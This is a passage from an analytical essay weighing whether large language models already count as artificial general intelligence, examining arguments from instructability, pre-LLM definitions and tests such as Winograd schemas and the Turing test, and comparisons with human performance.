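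- Languages: they converse in dozens, and can translate between two languages even if the training data contains no translations from one to the other.
- Instructability: they can take on a new task from a description or a few examples. The essay's example is to find "equiantonyms", which are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow".

The argument depends mainly on instructability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would still call a system narrow if engineers had trained it on one chosen task after another, even if it covered a wide range of topics, languages and modalities. They consider in-context learning especially important because it extends a model's range from what was in its training data to "anything that can be described". They want to measure general intelligence with a scorecard, not a yes-or-no test, yet they see a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow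 and general systems. Instructability helps to reconcile these two claims, because a system either can or can't take on tasks from outside a fixed list, while how well it does them is a matter of degree.

They compare the LLMs of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer built in 1945. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer did one kind of calculation. ENIAC could repeat instructions and choose between them depending on a result, so its users could program it for all kinds. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Norvig made the same point in a LinkedIn post quoted in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*. He wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", just as powered flight arrived in 1903 with a plane that hardly anyone would want to travel in today.

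The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They pointed out that technologies often have uses their inventors never had in mind. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers. Both technologies are very general without being AGI.

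This is a good objection to the ENIAC comparison, since ENIAC itself was general-purpose without being intelligent. It is weaker against LLMs. A graphics chip needs a new program for each new job, and the web does nothing with a request to summarise a contract, but an LLM can attempt the job from the request alone. The comparison has another weakness. Computer scientists can state exactly which operations a machine needs in order to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Nobody has a similar list for intelligence, so nobody can check LLMs against it. Marcus and Davis make roughly this point about the claim that "the most important parts" of AGI already exist: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route."

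Marcus and Davis also denied that the models were competent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the models could do nearly any information task that people can do, so long as someone can put it into words and measure the result. Marcus and Davis answered that LLMs couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or avoid making things up. They said that Legg, who suggested the name AGI, agreed that the essay had lowered the standard for it. Their examples are now more dated than their argument. By the end of 2025, as Agüera y Arcas told Crockett, models from Google and OpenAI were doing very well on Mathematical Olympiad problems.

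### Systems without labels that stayed narrow

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without human labels. It was given the rules but no games between people, and began by playing random moves against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network takes a position and estimates the final result and the probability of each possible move. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the actual result and the moves favored by the search. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games.

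The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be "general *and* strong". This description fits the method, which worked on all three games with almost no changes. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network, like Deep Blue, could not play Go, which shows that a general method can produce narrow systems.

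Agüera y Arcas could reply that AlphaZero learned from wins and losses, which is reinforcement learning and not what he means by unsupervised training. But a network could also train on millions of unlabelled photographs of faces, learning to fill in whatever part of each picture the training program hides. This is unsupervised in the same sense as an LLM's pretraining, because the hidden part supplies the right answer. The network might become extremely good at completing faces, but it couldn't fill in a tax return. Agüera y Arcas would probably accept this, since he included image synthesis in the list of narrow tasks he gave the Hindustan Times, and engineers can train image generators on unlabelled pictures.

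So the premise about training without labels is true only because it also says "on broad data".

### Gato, which learned hundreds of tasks from demonstrations

If broad data were enough to make a system general, a system trained on demonstrations of many chosen tasks should be general too. DeepMind built such a system, Gato, and described it in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato was a single network with 1.2 billion weights, trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The team turned everything into tokens, including button presses and the robot's joint movements, and trained the network to predict the next token. Most of the demonstrations came from specialist programs that had each learned one task.

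Reed and colleagues call this training "purely supervised", but they used the same penalty as for an LLM, except that they counted it only for text and actions. The difference between supervised and unsupervised training therefore lies in why the data was created, not in the formula. People wrote web pages for their own reasons, while DeepMind recorded the demonstrations to teach Gato particular tasks.

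On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least half as well as the specialist, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. It was much worse at new tasks. The researchers wanted to teach it these by putting a demonstration in the prompt, but its context window of 1,024 tokens was too short for a useful one, so they had to train it further. For example, Gato had already learned to stack a red block on a blue one. To get it to stack blue on green, a task a person would have understood from one sentence, they spent nearly three hours collecting 500 new demonstrations. It then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. Gato's broad earlier training clearly helped with stacking, but it didn't help at all on an Atari boxing game that the team had held back.

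*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for everything. Later projects often started from a model already trained on text and images, partly because, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) notes, training from scratch takes so much computing power. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such system, which follows instructions in ordinary language to move objects, play games and operate software. In simulated rooms it had not seen before, it succeeded in 83% of its attempts to pick up objects. Its makers also had to train it on demonstrations of these activities.

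### Breadth and prompting carry the argument

| System | Source of the right answers in training | Range of the data | Takes a new task from a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | Human labels | Handwritten digits | No |
| AlphaZero | Its own games and search | One game per network | No |
| Imagined face model | Hidden parts of the pictures | Faces | No |
| Gato | Recorded actions, and text | 604 tasks | No, it needed more training |
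| GPT-3 | The next token | Web pages and books | Often |

Unlike AlphaZero and the face model, GPT-3 could regularly do something new because a user asked for it. All three trained without human labels, so the lack of labels doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3 differed from the other two in training on text about nearly everything and in learning to work out the task from the prompt.

Labels still matter for a practical reason. Radford and colleagues noted that the two most ambitious attempts to train a language system on many tasks at once had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and task. They doubted that anyone could prepare enough labelled data to reach generality that way. Training on unlabelled text avoids the problem because people have already written the text. Doing without labels is therefore a practical way to get breadth, but it isn't what makes a model general. If a company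 paid people to write answers to billions of varied requests, and a model trained only on that data could handle new kinds of requests, it would be odd to call the model narrow because its data had labels.

The premise would be more convincing as the claim that a model is not narrow if it has trained on broad enough data to take new tasks from a prompt. That version classifies the hard cases correctly, and LLMs satisfy it. But it gives up a particular moment when AI became general, which Agüera y Arcas seems to want. The change looks gradual, since GPT-2 could take a few tasks from a prompt and did most of them badly, while GPT-3 could take many more.

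### What post-training does to the argument

GPT-3 had no post-training when it was tested in 2020. Current models have a lot, much of it on tasks their developers chose, such as programming and mathematics. Brown and colleagues expected something like this. They noted that pretraining treats every token as equally important, and that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict. They thought prediction alone would probably reach a limit, and suggested adding human feedback and reinforcement learning.

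Post-training doesn't make the models narrow again. It would do so only if it removed their ability to do other things. A model with extra training in programming can still write a letter of condolence, just as someone who trains as a plumber can still cook and read a map.

Training for specific tasks weakens some of the evidence that models are general. A model may do well in a programming test because its developers trained it on thousands of similar problems, which is how engineers have always built narrow AI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar point about professional exams: a person who passes the bar exam probably has a wide range of legal skills, but developers often tune a model to the exact types of question in the exam. Marcus and Davis add that outsiders don't know how many law exams GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had trained on. The best evidence for the training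 argument therefore comes from tasks that no developer would have thought to prepare for, such as removing symbols from words or conversing in a language with hardly any written texts.

Requiring competence as well as range somewhat weakens the claim that unsupervised training made AI general. GPT-3 is the clearest case of a model whose range came from prediction alone, and it was poor at many of the things it attempted. Today's models are far more competent, partly because of post-training on tasks that people selected. Someone who thinks GPT-3 was already good enough can credit unsupervised training alone, but anyone who thinks AGI requires the competence of current models has to give post-training some of the credit, even if they accept that the range came from pretraining.

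### Between narrow and general

A system can be neither narrow nor general, even though the words are nearly opposites. The General Problem Solver was not limited to one task, but Pennachin and Goertzel didn't consider it really general. Gato is also hard to classify. It is narrow by the standard of the *Noema* essay, since DeepMind chose its tasks, but it seems strange to put a system that chats and stacks blocks in the same category as one that only reads digits.

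One can avoid the problem by using "general" to mean "not confined to a fixed set of tasks". The step then holds by definition, and LLMs have been general since about 2020. But the word then implies rather little, because a model could be general and still be unable to do whole classes of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig restrict their own claim to information tasks that someone can pose in words and score. This excludes fixing a leaking pipe and any task whose results nobody can measure.

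Sloan, who agrees that AGI is here, says that the models have enormous "immediate generality" but lack the "eventual generality" of a diligent person. A new employee may be useless on the first day and excellent after a year, while a model is often impressive on the first day but doesn't get better by doing the job unless someone retrains it or gives it notes. Sloan doesn't think this gap affects whether the models should be called AGI. His rule is that if people are distinguishing flavours of generality, they are already talking about AGI. The rule is too generous, because it would also have made the General Problem Solver an AGI.

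The training argument gives a good reason to think that LLMs have immediate generality, since pretraining on broad text explains how a model can attempt a task its designers never considered. It gives no reason to expect eventual generality, because pretraining ends before the model starts work.

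## Judging today's models by the expectations of the year 2000

Agüera y Arcas's second argument is a thought experiment. Someone takes today's Gemini back to 2000, when AI researchers were looking for a way to separate "real" AI from programs that only recognised faces or speech, and asks people whether it is AGI. He told the Hindustan Times that few would doubt it. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument but goes back only seven years. According to the summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026), a podcast interview from May, he believes AGI "in some meaningful sense may already be here", even though people keep changing the criteria for it.

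Vinyals has chosen an audience that is harder to convince. In 2000 hardly anyone had heard the term AGI, but by 2019 researchers had been using it for more than a decade. OpenAI's charter already defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. An OpenAI employee from 2019 might be astonished by a current model and still say it falls short of the charter's definition.

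So the answer could depend on whether the time traveller asks the public or AI researchers, and on whether those people go by their impressions or by a written definition from the time.

### What the public would say

Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that if you asked "anybody on the street" in 2000 whether one of today's leading systems was intelligent, they would say yes, of course. He is very likely right. People who used computers for spreadsheets and email would see one that could discuss science, draft a will and build a website. But "intelligent" is a lower standard than "AGI", and the model would seem more intelligent than it is partly because it could describe discoveries from the next twenty-five years or so.

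People have been badly wrong about a talking computer before. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If someone typed "I am unhappy about my job", it might reply "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" It had no information about jobs or unhappiness. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He was disturbed that brief contact with a simple program could give ordinary people such a strong illusion.

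A first impression is therefore poor evidence. However, ELIZA fails as soon as someone asks it to add two numbers or summarise a letter, and a current model can do both. If people in 2000 had a month with Gemini instead of five minutes, they would find real faults, but different ones from ELIZA's.

Some of those faults would be surprisingly basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four closely related questions. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A patient user in 2000 would also notice that the model had forgotten yesterday's conversation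 unless software had saved it. That user would probably still call the model intelligent but, unlike the person on the street, might hesitate to call it "general".

### What researchers would say

We can't know how researchers in 2000 would have judged today's models, but several of them still give interviews. Voss, Goertzel and Legg, who together settled on the term "AGI", have all declined to apply it to LLMs. This counts against Agüera y Arcas's argument but doesn't settle the question, because their standards may have changed in the past 25 years. Goertzel and Voss also have AGI projects of their own, which gives them a reason to find LLMs wanting.

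Legg's position is the most interesting because he works for the same company as Agüera y Arcas and is generally optimistic about AI. After Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay in *Noema* in 2023, Marcus and Davis asked Legg on X whether he accepted its argument. He answered that the essay used a lower bar for AGI than his. He didn't regard the models as narrow either. Later in autumn 2023 he co-wrote a DeepMind paper with a scale on which the chatbots of the time counted as "emerging AGI". In December 2025 he told Google DeepMind's podcast that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, had about an even chance of arriving by 2028. Legg therefore seems to agree with Agüera y Arcas about what LLMs are like, but requires more competence before he will call them AGI without a qualifier.

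Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects on different grounds. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

Researchers' writing from before LLMs existed is better evidence, since the models can't have influenced it. The Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay from that period, suggests that a reasonable definition of intelligence is the ability to do the range of things humans can do, as flexibly as they do, and to learn them the way humans learn. Someone using that definition would be impressed by Gemini's range, and would then ask how it had learned.

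### The founding definitions, clause by clause

Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems to rival the brain in complexity and speed. Today's computers easily meet the speed requirement. Complexity is harder to judge, because the leading developers don't publish the size of their models and nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one connection between neurons.

His systems must also acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. Today's models clearly manipulate and reason with it. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and OpenAI then used its public model, GPT-6 Astra, to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Models are weaker at acquiring knowledge, because they do most of their learning in training and keep little of what they pick up afterwards.

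Gubrud's last condition is that the systems be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. No current system comes close. A model can write a mine's maintenance schedule, but it can't go down the mine to replace a pump, and it isn't reliable enough to run the mine alone. Because Gubrud built his definition around replacing people, a system that fails this condition doesn't meet the definition.

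Goertzel and Pennachin set a lower standard in their preface, where they wrote that an AGI can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Current LLMs meet this standard easily.

It can also learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when its makers created it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, where the player has to work out even the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.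 The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

These are fair examples of learning to do something new, and they satisfy the wording of the preface. They also show how much the models depend on what the surrounding software lets them keep. The book's opening chapter sets a higher standard, which is that a system should get better at new types of problem as it gains experience. Carrying notes from practice to test is only a modest version of that.

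The remaining requirement is "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". In ARC-AGI-3 Astra chose its own subgoals, which shows some degree of self-control. Its self-understanding is more doubtful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that leading models preferred their own output to better work by people. But humans do this too, and "reasonable" is so vague that whether the models pass depends on how strict the judge is.

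Today's models fail Gubrud's definition and arguably meet the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, so the claim that LLMs would have counted as AGI "by the definitions of the time" depends on which definition is meant.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Such loose definitions leave room for argument, so researchers also set tests in advance. Agüera y Arcas uses one of these tests, the Winograd Schema Challenge, to date the arrival of AGI. He writes in *What is Intelligence?* that sequence models, the family that includes LLMs, had begun to beat it decisively by 2019, and that this "roughly coincided" with the arrival of real AI.

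The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used an example of this kind in his doctoral thesis in 1972. Levesque's best-known example asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

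The sentences come in pairs so that simple tricks don't work. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, scoring 50% overall. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. Davis wrote most of the sentences in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the organisers used a preliminary set of 60 pronoun puzzles from published texts, and the best of six programs got 58%. The scores below are for the standard set of 273 sentences.

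| System | Year | Tuned on labelled pronoun puzzles? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule-based program that searched the web for relevant facts | 2018 | No | 57.1% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT, a Google language model | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% on about half of these sentences, so RoBERTa's result was close to human performance. But *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) also makes clear that the model was fine-tuned. RoBERTa had first learned from unlabelled text, like an LLM. The researchers then trained it further on WinoGrande, a collection of some 44,000 similar puzzles, with answers, that paid workers had written on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

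This undermines dating AGI's arrival to the 2019 result. By Agüera y Arcas's own account, engineers make narrow AI by choosing a task, collecting thousands of labelled examples and training a network on them. Pretraining on unlabelled text did matter, since neural networks without it had scored no more than about 62% on the full set. But the tuned RoBERTa could only choose between two nouns and could not do other tasks, such as translation.

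GPT-3 is a much better example for him. It scored 88.3% in 2020 with no tuning on the task, and the same weights could attempt dozens of other tasks. Using GPT-3 moves the date by only a few months, which is well within "roughly", but it changes the reason. GPT-3 is a candidate for general AI because of everything else it could do, and a good score on pronouns adds fairly little to that.

Even the untuned score needs some caution. The sentences had been on the web for years, and OpenAI's researchers found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data, although its score on the others was only slightly lower. Simple word associations could also solve 37 of the 273 sentences, according to a study cited by Kocijan and colleagues. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs more often than trees, so a program can answer without any idea of what happened.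 When another team corrected for problems of this kind in the data, the training and the scoring, existing models' results fell considerably.

### A job, a degree and a cup of coffee

Other tests from before LLMs were harder to prepare for because they involved open-ended activities in the world.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably. His lecture slides list sample occupations, including computer programmer, receptionist, financial examiner, convention planner and housekeeping cleaner. He thought building a special program for each job would be cheating, and wanted general systems that people could teach.

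Today's models fit that last requirement well and can do large parts of the office jobs on his list, but they are less good at whole jobs. In November 2026, Hong's employer, the research group Epoch AI, tried six leading models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Epoch's standard may be higher than "acceptable", but Epoch is also one of the more favourable workplaces for an LLM, since nearly all its work happens on a computer. The models are still far from being able to do the cleaning job. They have made substantial progress on Nilsson's test but haven't passed it.

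MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the coffee test to a July 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not been in before. AI researchers later turned his prediction into a test. The robot has to find the kitchen, identify the coffee machine, and locate the water, the coffee and a mug in a house that nobody has prepared for it. The simulated humanoid gives some idea of how far robots are from passing. It worked in rooms it hadn't seen before, but it had practised each task and still failed about four times in ten.

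In 2012, Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot must enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students, and get its degree. LLMs do very well in exams, but a student must also complete laboratory sessions and group projects, and use in the third year what she learned in the first. No robot is known to have earned a degree this way.

Marcus proposed the most specific tests. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of the decade, and with Davis's help he named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

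- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five tasks. He never took the bet, which now looks risky for Marcus with three years to go. The proof task is nearly done, as the Navier–Stokes case illustrates. Current models can discuss a novel in detail, and a judge would probably pass them on that task too. The film and code tasks depend on how strictly the judge reads "accurately" and "bug-free", and few human programmers meet a strict "bug-free" standard either. Only the cooking task is clearly still beyond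 current AI.

The models have come much closer to passing tests that can be done entirely on a computer than to passing those that require a body or take several years. No single result will decide whether the models count as general AI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

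### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

Agüera y Arcas writes that since machines beat the Winograd challenge, "we have simply been moving the goalposts." The complaint is old. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability people had thought uniquely human, people decide it was only mechanical after all.

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, reply that the test was a poor proxy. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronouns, because people do. Then machines did it by learning patterns from enormous amounts of text, and many of them couldn't pick out the correct explanation for their own answers. In that case it was reasonable to stop relying on the test, because the results had exposed a weakness in it.

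Both accounts could describe the same behaviour, in which a machine passes a test and critics ask for something else. One way to tell them apart is to check whether anyone said before the machine passed that it could do so without the ability being tested. For Winograd schemas, several people did. Hofstadter warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks to solve the puzzles "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever." Another researcher guessed that a smart graduate student could crack the challenge, and a graduate student, Kocijan, did build the first system to do much better than chance. In 2013 others suggested that programs should have to explain their answers. The reasons for abandoning this test were therefore not all invented afterwards.

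This check can fail. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes be bored with chess. He changed his mind when Deep Blue won. He had moved his own goalposts, but he was right to, because Deep Blue could only play chess. A missing prediction shows that people were surprised, but we can't tell whether the test was a bad one without looking at what else the machine can do.

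Kocijan and colleagues gave up on Winograd schemas and suggested broader tests, such as giving free-form answers about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Current models now do both every day. The critics who proposed these better tests include Marcus and Davis, two of the firmest opponents of the claim that AGI is here.

Some newer demands were not part of the old idea. Neither founding definition requires a system to learn from far less text than a person reads, as Bach demands, or to do prizewinning work. In a later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus agreed to a list of ten tasks that drops the cook and adds Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system must complete eight of the ten, so it has to manage at least one of those three. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*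 complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair, since most people will never do anything of the kind.

Definitions of general AI have also become easier to meet. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Gubrud's definition also covered physical work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most of the field dropped physical activities from its definitions when robotics fell behind the rest of computing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about information tasks fits this narrower definition, and Marcus and Davis called the pair's essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting".

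The requirement that a system do physical work is therefore older than the term AGI, although Goertzel and Pennachin didn't include it in their preface. The requirement that it learn from its own experience has a stronger claim to be part of the original idea, because they included it in the opening chapter of the 2007 book.

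## The argument from comparison with human performance

The fullest recent case that AGI exists doesn't depend on what anyone meant by the term in 1997 or 2007. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February, start from people instead. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head before deciding that she is intelligent. We talk to her and see what she can do. Agüera y Arcas makes the same comparison in passing when he says that the models do many things better than he can. Chen and colleagues turn it into an argument, which runs roughly like this:

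1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit a person with it because of what they say and do.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current LLMs meet that standard.
5. The best explanation of their behaviour is that they have general intelligence too.

The four of them (a philosopher, a linguist and two professors of data science) assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the Comment among philosophers, quotes their starting definition, by which a generally intelligent system can handle nearly every mental task that people can. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. Erika Johnson, in an account of the Comment for the University of California, adds that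 they look for both breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (doing well in those areas rather than just making an attempt).

They also list four things that general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection: few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality.
- Universal mastery: no individual can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness: the brain is one design for intelligence, and there may be others.
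- Superintelligence: a general system needn't surpass people.

All of this is reasonable, but the point that no person has mastered everything only excuses a model for failing at things that many people can't do either, such as reading Finnish. Most people can remember what they did yesterday, so the point doesn't excuse a model that can't.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first, which they called Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best models had reached the expert tier, and pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

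Several philosophers thought the Comment dealt with objections too quickly. Will Conner suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues grant that LLMs don't form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. This is a decent defense of the claim that LLMs are intelligent, but a weaker defense of the claim that they are AGI, because Goertzel and Pennachin's preface asked for autonomous self-control. The blog post *Turing cycles* also criticizes the Comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in the Comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

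### From behaviour to intelligence

On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to using the same standard of evidence for people and machines. In a grocery shop, he said, we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and nobody would call the extra caution a bias. Similarly, the fact that a speaker is human is part of our evidence that the speaker is intelligent. Maudlin thinks output alone can never be enough to show intelligence, because in principle a huge look-up table could produce it.

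He is right that background knowledge matters. If a stranger on a train explains a legal contract clearly, you can safely assume she can also follow a film and find her way home, because those abilities go together in people. We know much less about which abilities go together in LLMs. That justifies asking for more evidence, and more varied evidence, before calling a machine intelligent, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence however much there is.

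Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. He argues that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we needn't also appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

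No machine could pass that test, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. People might not pass it either. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, we would presumably say they had explained human intelligence, not shown that it never existed. Saying that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it gets a long multiplication right. Leon Bergen, a linguist who co-wrote the Comment, told the university that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

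### The Turing test

Some of the evidence for the lowest tier comes from the same university. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-person version of the test, which is close to the one Turing described. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Comment.) An interrogator exchanged text messages for up to five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, both trying to seem human, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and analysed 1,023 games.

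If the interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the program about half the time.

| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | None needed | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

GPT-4.5 outperformed the real people it competed against only when it was playing a character. The persona prompt described a 19-year-old who liked video games, was a bit nerdy and introverted, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. The model was also instructed not to pretend to know much about the world. When the prompt gave it background information but no character, it lost nearly two-thirds of its games.

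GPT-4.5 did better when it appeared to know less, which is odd for a test of intelligence. The interrogators' behaviour explains why. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave a witness's ignorance as the reason for judging it human, they tended to be right. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test directly measures how humanlike a system is, which is not the same as how intelligent it is.

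Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona prompt undermines their Turing test result. They argue that developers could train the same behaviour into the model, and that much of an LLM's flexibility comes from how easily a prompt can change what it does. This is a fair point, and it fits Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's emphasis on instructability. But the median game had only eight messages, which is too few to learn much about the range of a stranger's abilities. The experiment is good evidence that a model can hold an adequate conversation, which few people doubted by 2026.

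### The published reply, and how its facts have aged

*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (*Nature*, 2026) is a short reply to the Comment. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that success on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) doesn't show robust competence in the world, and that people who say AGI has arrived have changed what the term means.

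They are partly right about the meaning of the term. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, and that people later redefined it in terms of benchmarks or economically useful work. The early definitions do stress learning, and Goertzel and Pennachin's includes autonomy, which Chen and colleagues leave out. But the economic reading goes back to Gubrud's 1997 definition, which was about replacing people in industrial and military work. Chen and colleagues also ask for more than the founders did in one respect, because "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" covers more than the "variety of complex problems" in the 2007 preface.

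Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including ones they haven't seen before, but this doesn't show that they can reason abstractly. The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because a pigeon's limits become obvious from its behaviour as soon as we give it a different kind of task. The example supports testing a system on many kinds of tasks, including ones its trainers didn't prepare it for.

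Many of their other claims are about what models could and couldn't do in early 2026, and several are now out of date.

#### Long tasks

They say LLMs "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and had models attempt them too. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

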